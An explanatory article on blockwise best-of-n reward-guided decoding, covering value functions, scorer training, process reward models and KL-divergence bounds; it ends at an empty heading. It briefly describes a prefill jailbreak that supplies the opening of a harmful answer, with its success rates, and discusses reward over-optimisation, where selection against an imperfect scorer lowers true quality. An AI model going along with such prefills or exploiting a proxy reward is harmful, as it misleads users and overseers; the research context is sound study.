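# Blockwise best-of-n sampling and the choice of segment size in reward-guided decoding

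## What is blockwise best-of-n sampling?

Blockwise best-of-n sampling is a method for steering a language model's output while the model produces it, without retraining the model. The model drafts several alternative continuations, called blocks, each a few tokens or a few sentences long. A second model, the scorer, gives each block a numerical score. The program keeps the highest-scoring block, discards the others, and repeats from the new end of the text until the response is complete. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method as a middle way between two older ones, which intervene once per response and once per token. The block length can be chosen freely and has a large effect on the results.

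### Tokens, rewards and the base model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again, until it draws a special end token. The probability of a whole response y of T tokens is therefore a product:

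$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

π_ref is the base model, the frozen language model that generates all the candidate text. Because it samples at random, the same prompt yields different responses on different runs, and selection methods rely on some being better than others.

Choosing the best candidate requires a way to score them, usually a reward model, which is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built one for a system that answered questions by browsing the web. They collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which people marked which of two answers to the same question they preferred, and trained the final reward models on around 16,000 of them. The difference between two scores gives the log-odds that a person prefers one answer to the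 other, so a gap of 0 means even odds and a gap of 1 means about a 73% chance. A single score means little by itself. Rewards can also be defined without human judgments. In one experiment, Mudgal and colleagues rewarded long responses.

Developers most often use a reward model to train the language model, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) list three drawbacks: training a large model is expensive, the usual algorithm needs two more models in memory besides the reward model, and developers must train again whenever the preference data change. Leaving the base model frozen avoids these problems, and it lets developers change one part of the system without retraining the others. Mudgal and colleagues used an existing scorer with a different base model, and combined a helpfulness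 score with a length score, without any new training. However, generating each response takes more computation.

### KL divergence from the base model

Steering changes which responses come out and how often. The standard measure of that change is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) between the steered distribution π and the base model:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

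The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the steered system, of the logarithm of how many times likelier steering made each response. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero when steering changes nothing. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy case with only two possible outputs, equally probable, one of them better. Drawing twice and keeping the better output raises its probability from 1/2 to 3/4, at a divergence of 0.13 nats. As the number of draws grows, the probability approaches 1 and the divergence approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats.

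People limit the divergence for two reasons. The base model has abilities that the scorer does not measure, and a distribution close to the base model's should preserve most of them. The other reason is that the scorer is only a stand-in for the quality people care about. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what follows from that. They let one large reward model play the part of human judgement, trained other reward models on its verdicts, and then selected responses with those. As the selection grew stronger, the large model's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n its course fitted a simple curve,

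$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

where α and β depend on the reward model that does the selecting. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and beyond that point further selection does harm. This is over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues had fitted the curve on up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it still held at 60,000, a divergence of about 10 nats.

KL divergence is still a rough measure. In the same experiments, reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable gain, and Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. Some changes to a model's output add many nats without changing the reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal.

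### Choosing once, or at every token

Best-of-n, the simplest way to use a scorer, samples n complete responses, scores each, and returns the one with the highest reward. Nakano and colleagues did this with 4, 16 or 64 answers. For their largest model, people preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning against the same kind of reward model.

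Standard best-of-n sampling is slow and takes a lot of computation because the base model must finish all n responses before the user sees a word. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) describes the method as "extremely effective" but computationally impractical even for moderate n.

Best-of-n can only return responses that the base model generates. If one response in a thousand is good, it takes about 693 samples to have an even chance of seeing a good one. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) tested such a case, using an attack that supplies the opening of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. The attack succeeded 54% of the time against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and still succeeded 34% of the time with best-of-64 sampling.

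Raising n further can make responses worse because of over-optimisation. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that, with an imperfect reward model, the quality of best-of-n degrades once n passes a threshold. In their experiments, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as n grew. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure success by how often the chosen response beats one from the base model. They proved that best-of-n is optimal on that measure when n is well tuned, but too large an n still worsens the results.

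Tokenwise guidance goes to the other extreme and intervenes at every token. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained a small classifier to look at an unfinished text and predict whether the finished text would have some attribute a, such as formality. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}, a) \propto P(a \mid x_{1:i}) \, P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})$$

so at each step the program multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate token by the classifier's prediction, rescales the products to sum to one, and draws the next token from the result. The prediction concerns the future of the text, which lets the method plan a little. Asked for a second line that rhymes with "fear" after exactly ten syllables, the system could have written "clear" after seven; it wrote "pretty" first, and "clear" then fell in the right place. On the opening lines of 154 Shakespeare couplets, 44% of its completions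 met the requirements of metre, rhyme and sentence ending, against none for the unsteered model and 21% for a fine-tuned one.

With a general reward in place of a yes-or-no attribute, the rule for the next token z after a partial response y^t of t tokens becomes

$$\pi(z \mid x, y^t) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x, y^t)\, e^{\lambda V(x, y^t, z)}$$

V is the value function, the expected final reward if the base model continues from that point, and λ sets the steering strength. Mudgal and colleagues proved that this distribution gives the best tradeoff between expected reward and KL divergence at a single token. FUDGE's rule has the same form, with the logarithm of the classifier's probability in the exponent.

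Scoring each candidate token is slow in practice, because a conventional scorer has to reread the text with each candidate attached, so comparing k tokens takes k scorer calls for every token of output. Yang and Klein used a small classifier and scored only the 200 most likely tokens. Rashid and colleagues built a scorer that rates every possible next token in one call, and average generation time on a summarisation benchmark fell from 19.4 seconds to 2.99. The scorer must also rate fragments that may end mid-phrase, and *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained only on complete responses may give fragments arbitrary scores.

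### The blockwise algorithm

Mudgal and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, released their paper in October 2023 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. They applied best-of-n's rule, which is to sample several candidates and keep the highest-scoring one, to short blocks of text, using a FUDGE-like scorer for unfinished responses. They write K for the number of candidates and M for the block length, but this report uses n and B, following Beirami and colleagues.

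1. Begin with the prompt x and an empty response.
2. From the base model, independently sample n continuations of the prompt and the text kept so far, each B tokens long. A continuation that reaches the end token sooner stops there.
3. Attach each continuation to the prompt and the kept text, and score the result.
4. Keep the continuation with the highest score and discard the other n − 1.
5. If the kept continuation contains the end token, the response is finished. Otherwise go back to step 2.

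If y^t is the text kept so far and z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th candidate block, the rule for the next block is

$$z^{*} = \arg\max_{z_{(k)},\; k \in \{1,\dots,n\}} V\big(x, y^t, z_{(k)}\big), \qquad z_{(1)}, \dots, z_{(n)} \overset{\text{i.i.d.}}{\sim} \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y^t)$$

The method scores each candidate block together with all the text before it, so it can reject a well-written block that doesn't fit the context. Once it chooses a block, it never revises it. Mudgal and colleagues compare the method to a tree search that looks only one step ahead, and say that deeper search with large models would take too much compute.

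The rule is still used, with variations. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) keeps blocks at a fixed B tokens but changes n from one block to the next. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) applies the idea to models that fill in masked positions instead of writing strictly from left to right. Its method draws alternatives only for a block that scores below a threshold, and keeps the original unless an alternative scores higher.

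In this invented example, the prompt is "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?", n = 3 and B = 4. For simplicity, each word or full stop counts as one token.

| Round | Candidate block | Score of the text so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Throw the shirt away | 0.2 | discard |
| 1 | Blot the stain with | 0.6 | keep |
| 1 | Rub the stain hard | 0.3 | discard |
| 2 | hot water and soap | 0.4 | discard |
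| 2 | a clean dry cloth | 0.7 | discard |
| 2 | cold water. (plus the end token) | 0.8 | keep and stop |

The response is "Blot the stain with cold water." If "a clean dry cloth" had scored 0.9, the program would have kept it and begun a third round, and the end token in the rejected candidate would have had no effect.

The base model produced 24 tokens for a response of 8, and the scorer made six calls. Best-of-3 on complete responses of this length would also have taken 24 tokens, but only three scorer calls. Two of its three second halves would have continued "Throw the shirt away" and "Rub the stain hard", whereas here all three continue the highest-scoring first half, "Blot the stain with". If the two halves of a response were independent, only one complete response in nine would have both halves in the top third, and this fraction would shrink exponentially with more blocks. Beirami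 and colleagues make the same point when they say that blockwise selection in effect scores an exponentially large number of complete responses. This is the method's main attraction, and Mudgal and colleagues report reaching the reward of best-of-n with up to ten times fewer candidates. However, the method relies on the score of 0.6 for "Blot the stain with" being a reasonable estimate for an unfinished sentence that could still have ended in "bleach".

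### From the whole response down to a single token

If B is at least the length of the longest response the base model will write, every candidate contains the end token after one round, and the program returns the highest-scoring of n complete responses. This is identical to best-of-n, provided the scorer matches the reward model on finished text.

Setting B = 1 does not give tokenwise guidance. With B = 1, the program draws n tokens from the base model and takes the one with the highest score, so only the ranking of the tokens matters. The exponential rule also uses the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose the base model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, from worst to best. A token is chosen when it is drawn at least once and no better token is drawn. For n = 3, this gives the probabilities in the first row below. The other rows apply the exponential rule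 with λ = 1.

| Rule | Worst token | Middle token | Best token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 3 draws, any scores in this order | 0.027 | 0.702 | 0.271 |
| Exponential, scores 0, 1, 2 | 0.112 | 0.611 | 0.277 |
| Exponential, scores 0, 1, 10 | below 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

When the scorer rates the best token at 10 instead of 2, the exponential rule almost always picks that token, while best-of-3 picks it no more often than before. The scorer also has no effect on best-of-3 when all three draws are the same token, which happens about 86% of the time if the base model gives one token a probability of 0.95.

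For some other samplers, setting B = 1 in the blockwise form recovers the tokenwise form. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) describes one such reward-guided method, which keeps a population of partial responses and reweights them as they grow. Its target distribution is the same for every block size. Blockwise best-of-n has no such fixed target, and changing B changes the distribution over responses.

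The block length B affects the reward, the KL divergence from the base model, the amount of computation, and the waiting time. Shorter blocks give the scorer more chances to raise the reward, but each choice is based on less text. They also raise the upper bound on the KL divergence, which grows with the number of choices. For a response of 128 tokens with n = 4, the base model samples about 512 tokens whatever the block length, but decoding takes 4 scorer calls when B = 128, 32 when B = 16, and 512 when B = 1. Shorter blocks let the user see the first words sooner. With B = 16 they can be shown after 16 decoding steps, while with best-of-n they can be shown only when the longest candidate is finished.

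## How can a scorer judge an unfinished response?

Blockwise best-of-n compares blocks that stop partway through a response, but the reward is defined on the finished response. A block is worth keeping if the responses that continue from it tend to be good, and how well it reads by itself is only partial evidence of that. A useful score has to weight each possible ending by how likely the base model is to write it.

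### The value function

The value function does this weighing exactly. Mudgal and colleagues give a response no reward until it reaches the end token, and then its whole reward r(x, y). The value of a partial response y^t, or prefix, is the average final reward over everything the base model might write next:

$$V^{*}(x, y^t) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y^t)}\big[\, r(x, y^t, z) \,\big]$$

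Here z is the whole remainder of the response. In the wine example, suppose the prefix is "Blot the stain with" and the base model adds "cold water" 75% of the time, for a reward of 0.8, and "bleach" the other 25%, for a reward of 0. The value of the prefix is then 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The value of a finished response is its reward.

A program could estimate the value directly by having the base model complete the response from each candidate block many times and averaging the rewards. With 4 candidates and 16 completions of each, the first block alone would take 64 completions, as many as best-of-64 needs for the entire response. Developers therefore train a network, V_θ, to predict the average reward from the prefix alone.

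### Three ways to train the scorer

Mudgal and colleagues tried two training methods. CD-FUDGE (CD for controlled decoding) adapts the FUDGE classifier to general rewards. The base model writes a response, the reward model scores it once, and the network learns to predict that one score from every prefix of the response:

$$\mathcal{L}_F = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(V_\theta(x, y^t) - r(x, y)\big)^2$$

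The reward of one sample is a poor estimate of the average, but the prediction with the smallest squared error is the mean, so random differences between endings cancel out over many samples. Mudgal and colleagues proved that, under regularity conditions, training on this loss gives the same result as training on the true values would. The method needs responses from the base model, with one reward for each. If another model had written them, the network would learn to predict the average reward of that model's endings instead.

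CD-Q relies on a property of the value function called the Bellman identity: the value of a prefix equals the average value one token later. The network's target at each position is its own average prediction for the next position, and only the end of the response supplies a real reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_Q = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(V_\theta(x, y^t) - v_t\big)^2, \qquad v_t = \begin{cases} \sum_{z} \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x, y^t)\, V_\theta(x, y^t, z) & \text{if } y_t \text{ is not the end token} \\ r(x, y^t) & \text{if it is} \end{cases}$$

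In this formula z is a single token. Training treats v_t as a fixed number, although it comes from the same network, and information about the reward spreads backward from the end of the response. The responses can come from any source, because the average uses the base model's probabilities and ignores which token the original writer chose next. But the base model must be available during training to supply those probabilities. The targets are only as accurate as the network's current predictions, so early mistakes can spread.

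Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a scorer for long mathematical reasoning. They collected 14 solutions to each problem from four DeepSeek models of different sizes and cut each solution at four random points. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, then wrote a new completion from each cut. A program checked the final answers and put each completion in one of three classes κ: incorrect, correct, or unfinished at the length limit. The scorer f_θ is a classifier that predicts the class from the text so far. For a prefix y and a completion z, its loss is

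$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VGS}} = -\frac{1}{|z|}\sum_{h} \log f_\theta(x, y, z^{h})[\kappa]$$

where z^h is the first h tokens of the completion and f_θ[κ] is the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. The sum covers only the completion, because the small model wrote all of it and every point in it is therefore a fair starting point for predicting that model's success. The ideal classifier's probability for "correct" is the expected reward, if a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0.

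This method needs problems with checkable answers and a model small enough that generating millions of completions is practical. Wang and colleagues dropped the problems on which all 56 completions failed, which left about 2.5 million examples. The solutions from larger models included prefixes that the small model would seldom write, but the values still describe the small model's chances of finishing correctly. Wang and colleagues also used the scorer to guide models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and these might reach a correct answer from a prefix where the small model could not.

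### How accurate were the controlled decoding scorers?

Mudgal and colleagues checked their two scorers on pairs of complete responses from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people marked the more helpful or less harmful response. On the test pairs, CD-FUDGE scored the preferred response higher 62.9% of the time and CD-Q 63.1%, compared with 70.9% for the full reward model and 50% for guessing.

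Complete responses should be easy to score because there is no remaining text to predict, and a perfect value function would agree with the reward model on every pair. Both scorers still lost more than a third of the reward model's advantage over guessing. They did no better on the training pairs (63.2% and 62.4%), so memorising the training data was not the problem. Mudgal and colleagues attribute the gap to noisy training data, and call good performance on this test necessary but not sufficient for a reliable scorer.

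The second check used response length as the reward, so the right answer was known exactly. CD-FUDGE's predictions of length were much noisier than CD-Q's. In the same experiment, blockwise decoding with CD-Q matched best-of-n on the tradeoff between length and KL divergence, and CD-FUDGE did clearly worse. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that the noise was the reason, but they did not test this separately. Their explanation is plausible, since picking the highest of several noisy scores favours blocks that the scorer overrates. Both checks used complete responses, so neither measures how well the scorers predict from a prefix.

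### Expected reward and soft value

The value function gives the expected reward for a prefix if the base model writes the rest of the response without guidance. In practice, reward guidance continues after the prefix, which changes the expected reward.

The ideal tradeoff between reward and KL divergence over whole responses is the distribution

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

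where β is a temperature, and a lower β means stronger steering. To sample from this distribution one token at a time, a program has to know how much weight lies beyond each prefix, which means averaging the exponentiated reward over all completions. The soft value is the logarithm of that average, scaled by β:

$$Q_\beta(x, y^t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y^t)}\big[\, e^{r(x, y^t, z)/\beta} \,\big]$$

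*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives this formula and the matching tokenwise rule, which multiplies each token's probability under the base model by e^{Q_β/β}. This is the tokenwise guidance rule with λ = 1/β and the soft value in place of the expected reward. Mudgal and colleagues' proof that expected reward is optimal still holds, but it covers only the case where one token is steered and the base model generates the rest.

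For example, take β = 0.1 and two prefixes. One is sure to earn 0.5, and the other earns 0 or 1 with equal chance. Both have an expected reward of 0.5. The soft value of the safe prefix is also 0.5, but for the risky one it is

$$0.1 \times \log\big(0.5\, e^{0} + 0.5\, e^{10}\big) \approx 0.93$$

An exact sampler would therefore multiply the base model's odds of choosing the risky prefix over the safe one by about 74, while a rule that uses expected reward would score the two equally. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes how the soft value approaches the expected reward as the temperature rises, and the highest achievable reward as it falls to zero. At β = 10, for example, the risky prefix has a soft value of only 0.51.

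Blockwise best-of-n doesn't sample from this ideal distribution, but the risky prefix is also better for it, for a similar reason. If one more block will finish the response and the program draws four candidates for it, the chance that at least one earns 1 is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. If the scorer can recognise a candidate that earns 1, the risky prefix is worth 0.94 and the safe one still 0.5. A scorer trained on expected reward doesn't capture this difference.

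Training a network on e^{r/β} instead of r would give the soft value, but at β = 0.1 the targets for rewards between 0 and 1 range from 1 to about 22,000, so a few high-reward samples would dominate the loss. When every response is either right or wrong, the soft value and the expected reward both rise with the probability of a right answer, so they rank the candidates in the same order and select the same block.

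### Process reward models

Many systems use an existing scorer instead of training a value function. For mathematics this is often a process reward model, which reads a problem and the first steps of a solution and rates each step. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, distinguish discriminative models, which output a number for each step, from generative models, which write out a check of the reasoning. The probability a generative model gives to the word "correct" can serve as the score. Their generative model was trained on 8,000 step labels and outperformed discriminative models trained on about a hundred times as many. However, its written checks were usually 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long, far longer than a typical block.

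The meaning of a score depends on the labels used to train the scorer. Some process reward models are trained to find mistakes. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a prefix as correct if it contains no logical error so far, so no later step can repair a mistake. Expected reward, by contrast, can be near zero for a flawless start if the problem is too hard for the base model, and high for a flawed start if the base model usually corrects the mistake.

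Other process reward models estimate the chance that the base model will reach the right answer from a given step. This chance is the value function when a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The label for a step is usually K/N, where K is the number of N sampled continuations that succeed. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* that this label is noisy. With N = 16 and a true success rate of one half, its standard deviation is 0.125, so two equally good steps can easily receive labels of 6/16 and 10/16.

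Their remedy is a model that predicts a distribution over the success rate, with a mean μ, which serves as the score, and a concentration κ, which says how far to trust it. The standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa + 1}}$$

A score of 0.6 has an uncertainty of about 0.05 when κ = 99 and 0.2 when κ = 5. Li and colleagues trained four networks this way and used them to choose among 16 complete solutions to visual mathematics problems, penalising those with many uncertain steps. Average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with the same networks trained on K/N alone. A blockwise decoder could also use the uncertainty this way, but the experiment compared only finished solutions.

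Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, measured how closely the scores from a leading open process reward model match real chances of success. They took partial solutions by six language models, sampled completions from each, and compared the share of right answers with the model's score. The scores were consistently too high. The average gap was 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH500, a standard benchmark, and 0.24 to 0.51 on harder problems from the AIME competition.

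Overrating may do little harm in blockwise best-of-n. Park and colleagues note that only the order of the candidates matters for ranking. A scorer that overrates every block equally therefore still picks the right one. The error matters when a program uses the score as a probability. In one of their tests, the program used the scores to set how many solutions to sample, up to 64. With the uncorrected scorer, it sampled only about one per problem on MATH500, and the smallest model's accuracy fell from 47.6% to 22.8%.

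A scoring error that affects only some candidates is worse, because it can make the ranking wrong. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that these models often give high scores to steps that are plausible but wrong, so a wrong block may score as well as a right one. It attributes the bias partly to the training data, in which even failed solutions contain many correct steps before the first mistake.

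### Outcome reward models on unfinished text

Open-ended conversation has no clear steps to label, and most reward models for it are trained only on complete responses. These models can score a prefix without extra training, but the score can be unreliable. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) notes that cutting a response off mid-word can lower its score even when it is better than the other candidates.

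*From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem on HH-RLHF by cutting both responses in each pair to the same length and checking whether the reward model still scored the preferred one higher. It did for 57% of pairs when the responses were cut to 5 tokens, and for 60% at 50 tokens.

These figures are better than they look. Mudgal and colleagues' reward model reached only about 71% on the same dataset when it scored complete responses, so 100% is not a realistic target. Five tokens may also contain almost no information about which response will be better, and no scorer can make up for that. Xie and colleagues nevertheless take perfect agreement as their ideal. They prove that if a scorer always ranks prefixes in the same order as the finished responses, the search finds the best response at any block length. This condition is very strict. If one opening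 can lead to both the best and the worst response, and another only to a middling one, the scorer has to rate the two openings equally, even if their expected rewards differ.

In practice, they use a less demanding remedy, retraining the reward model on pairs of truncated responses. They drop pairs on which a reference reward model disagrees with the original preference, and give more weight to those on which it is confident. Across dialogue, summarisation and reasoning tasks, the new scorer improved existing search methods by 3.6% to 10.3% in GPT-4 evaluations. Cascade reward sampling, which uses variable block lengths, instead keeps the outcome reward model and ends each block where next-token entropy is high, on the claim that scores are accurate there.

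### How well do partial scores predict final scores?

Several papers compare a scorer's rating of a prefix with its later rating of the longer text. Quamar and colleagues did so in an appendix, using 50 prompts from HH-RLHF and responses of up to 128 tokens in blocks of 32. The correlation between partial and final scores was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. Kendall's τ, which compares only the order of the scores, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. Ignoring ties, the partial scores put about 71% of pairs in their final order after one block and 92% after three.

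They call their scorer a process reward model but also describe it as a general-purpose model trained on human preferences, so the result is better evidence about outcome reward models. After three blocks, the partial response also makes up at least three quarters of the final one, so the two would get similar scores even if the scorer could not predict the rest.

A simple model from Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, helps to interpret such numbers. If each token adds an independent random amount to the score, the correlation between the score after t tokens and the score after all T is

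$$\rho = \sqrt{t/T}$$

After one block of four, this gives a correlation of 0.5, almost exactly what Quamar and colleagues found, and after three it gives 0.87. In this model, nothing could predict the final score better than the running total, because the remaining tokens are pure chance. Even a good scorer could therefore show a correlation of only 0.5 after the first block, when three quarters of the response is still unwritten.

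Cheshmi and colleagues tested process reward models on mathematical reasoning. The correlation between the score of a partial reasoning step and the score at the end of that step passed 0.78 at 32 tokens and 0.9 at 64. In a separate comparison, the score halfway through a step explained 63% of the variation in the score at its end for one model and 72% for another. The results suggest that these models can score a step before it is complete, but they don't show that the score predicts whether the answer to the problem is correct.

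To choose a block, a scorer must compare responses to the same prompt. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81, across many prompts, between an outcome reward model's scores for the first 100 tokens and for the finished response. Pooling prompts raises this figure because some prompts lead to higher scores whatever the response. Responses shorter than 100 tokens also raise it because their two scores are identical. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* computed the correlation separately for each of 100 prompts and found that it was generally positive. *TreeBoN* (2024), however, argues that partial scores fluctuate from sentence to sentence and that a response with a low partial score can still finish with a very high one. These findings are compatible, because partial scores can correlate positively with final scores and still misrank many responses. Such mistakes matter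 because blockwise best-of-n cannot return to a block it has discarded.

The length at which scores become informative also depends on the scorer. Xie and colleagues measured the gap between a reward model's scores for two paired responses as the prefixes grew. With a 13-billion-parameter model, the gap reached 63% of its maximum after 15 tokens, while a much smaller model needed 35 tokens for a comparable result. Even when the gap is wide, the scorer can still prefer the wrong response.

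## How does block length change the distance from the base model?

Shorter blocks mean more choices per response, and each choice can add to the KL divergence from the base model. A simple formula gives an upper bound on the total divergence, and this bound doubles whenever the block length halves. The true divergence can be far below the bound when blocks are only a few tokens long.

### The bound for one choice

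Ordinary best-of-n makes one choice per response. If π^(n) is the distribution of the response it returns, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The right-hand side is 0.19 nats for n = 2, 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.17 for n = 64. Each doubling of n adds less than 0.7 nats.

To see where the formula comes from, arrange all possible responses to a prompt along a line from 0 to 1, from lowest reward to highest, and give each a stretch as long as its probability. Sampling from the base model is then the same as drawing a uniform random number between 0 and 1 and returning the response whose stretch it lands in. Best-of-n draws n such numbers and uses the largest. All n fall below a point v with probability vⁿ, so the largest has density nvⁿ⁻¹, while a single draw has density 1. The KL divergence between the two densities is

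$$\int_0^1 n v^{n-1} \log\left(n v^{n-1}\right) dv = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

where −1/n is the average of log v for the largest number.

This formula gives the divergence for the random numbers. The program returns only a response and discards the number's position within that response's stretch. Discarding information cannot increase KL divergence, so the formula is an upper bound for responses. The bound is nearly exact if every stretch is tiny, but it can be far too high if one response has a probability of one half.

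For several years researchers quoted the formula as an equality. Beirami and colleagues list six papers that did so, including the study of over-optimisation by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They proved that the formula is only an upper bound, and that it exceeds the true value by at most 2n(n − 1) times the chance that two samples from the base model are identical. With n = 4 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a match, the error is at most 0.024 nats. The formula is therefore a good approximation for long, varied responses.

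### Adding up the blocks

The blockwise bound follows from the chain rule of probability. Suppose the finished response y consists of the kept blocks b₁ to b_K, and write π_B^(n) for the distribution that blockwise decoding produces. Both the steered system and the base model give y a probability that is a product over blocks, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum:

$$\log \frac{\pi_B^{(n)}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{\pi_B^{(n)}(b_k \mid x, b_1, \dots, b_{k-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b_k \mid x, b_1, \dots, b_{k-1})}$$

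Averaged over the steered system's responses, the left side is the KL divergence for the whole response. On the right, each block contributes the divergence of a single best-of-n choice, given the text before it, and the bound for one choice applies to each of these. A response of |y| tokens has |y|/B blocks, rounded up, which gives the theorem that Beirami and colleagues proved:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_B^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_B^{(n)}}\left[\left\lceil \frac{|y|}{B} \right\rceil\right]\left(\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}\right)$$

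The formula uses the average length of the steered responses, so a scorer that favours long responses raises the bound. The scorer doesn't otherwise affect the bound. A scorer that ranked blocks alphabetically could move the output as far from the base model as a good scorer could, without improving the output.

The table applies the theorem to a response of 128 tokens with n = 4, where each block adds 0.636 nats. The last column gives the number of complete responses at which ordinary best-of-n has the same bound.

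| Block length B | Blocks | KL bound (nats) | Ordinary best-of-n with the same bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 0.64 | n = 4 |
| 32 | 4 | 2.55 | n ≈ 34 |
| 16 | 8 | 5.09 | n ≈ 440 |
| 8 | 16 | 10.2 | n ≈ 72,000 |

The base model generates about 512 tokens in every row. Best-of-34 would need about 4,350 tokens to reach the same bound as four blocks of 32 tokens, though an equal bound doesn't guarantee an equal reward. Choosing among four candidates four times allows 256 combinations, but the combinations share blocks, so they count for less than 256 independent responses.

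### Why the bound is loose for short blocks

The derivation loses the most when a few outputs hold most of the probability. In the toy case with two equally likely outputs, described earlier, the exact divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \log 2 - h(2^{-n}), \qquad h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

If a block has two equally likely outputs with different rewards, the KL divergence from the base model is 0.46 nats at n = 4, while the formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives 0.64. The divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69 nats), but the formula keeps growing and reaches 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

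The formula also overestimates the distance for some real prompts. Beirami and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on questions including "What is the capital of France?", which has few plausible answers. For such prompts, the formula was already clearly too high at around n = 20.

When blocks are short, most candidates can be identical even though complete responses would almost always differ. Suppose the base model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.95 at every step. The most likely block then has a probability of 0.95 at B = 1, 0.44 at B = 16 and 0.0014 at B = 128.

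With n = 4 and B = 1, all four candidates are the most likely token 81% of the time. If there is only one alternative token, the exact divergence is 0.05 nats when the most likely token scores higher and 0.12 nats when the alternative does. The bound is 0.64 nats in both cases. Over 128 single-token blocks, the bound adds up to 81 nats, which is a poor guide to the true divergence.

Beirami and colleagues propose a tighter estimate, which uses the probability ε that the base model gave to the chosen output:

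$$\hat{D}(\varepsilon) = \int_0^{1-\varepsilon} n v^{n-1} \log\left(n v^{n-1}\right) dv + \left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\right)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}$$

The estimate treats the chosen output as a single stretch of length ε at the top of the line and applies the smooth formula to the rest. In the single-token example, its average is 0.05 nats when the favourite scores higher and 0.16 nats when the alternative does. Beirami and colleagues proved that the estimate never exceeds the old formula. They conjecture that its average is never below the true divergence, and found no exception in tens of thousands of random tests. If the conjecture holds, adding the estimates for all the blocks would give a much better figure for short blocks than the theorem does.

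Mudgal and colleagues plot reward against KL divergence, but for best-of-n and blockwise decoding they use these loose upper bounds as the KL values. The true divergence may be smaller, so both methods may offer a better tradeoff than the plots show. The error is likely to be larger for short blocks, which biases comparisons between block lengths against them. Mudgal and colleagues focus on KL values below 10 because they expect significant over-optimisation beyond that. With n = 4 and 128 tokens, the bound for blocks of 8 tokens exceeds this limit, even though the true divergence may be well below 10.

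### How close is best-of-n to the best possible tradeoff?

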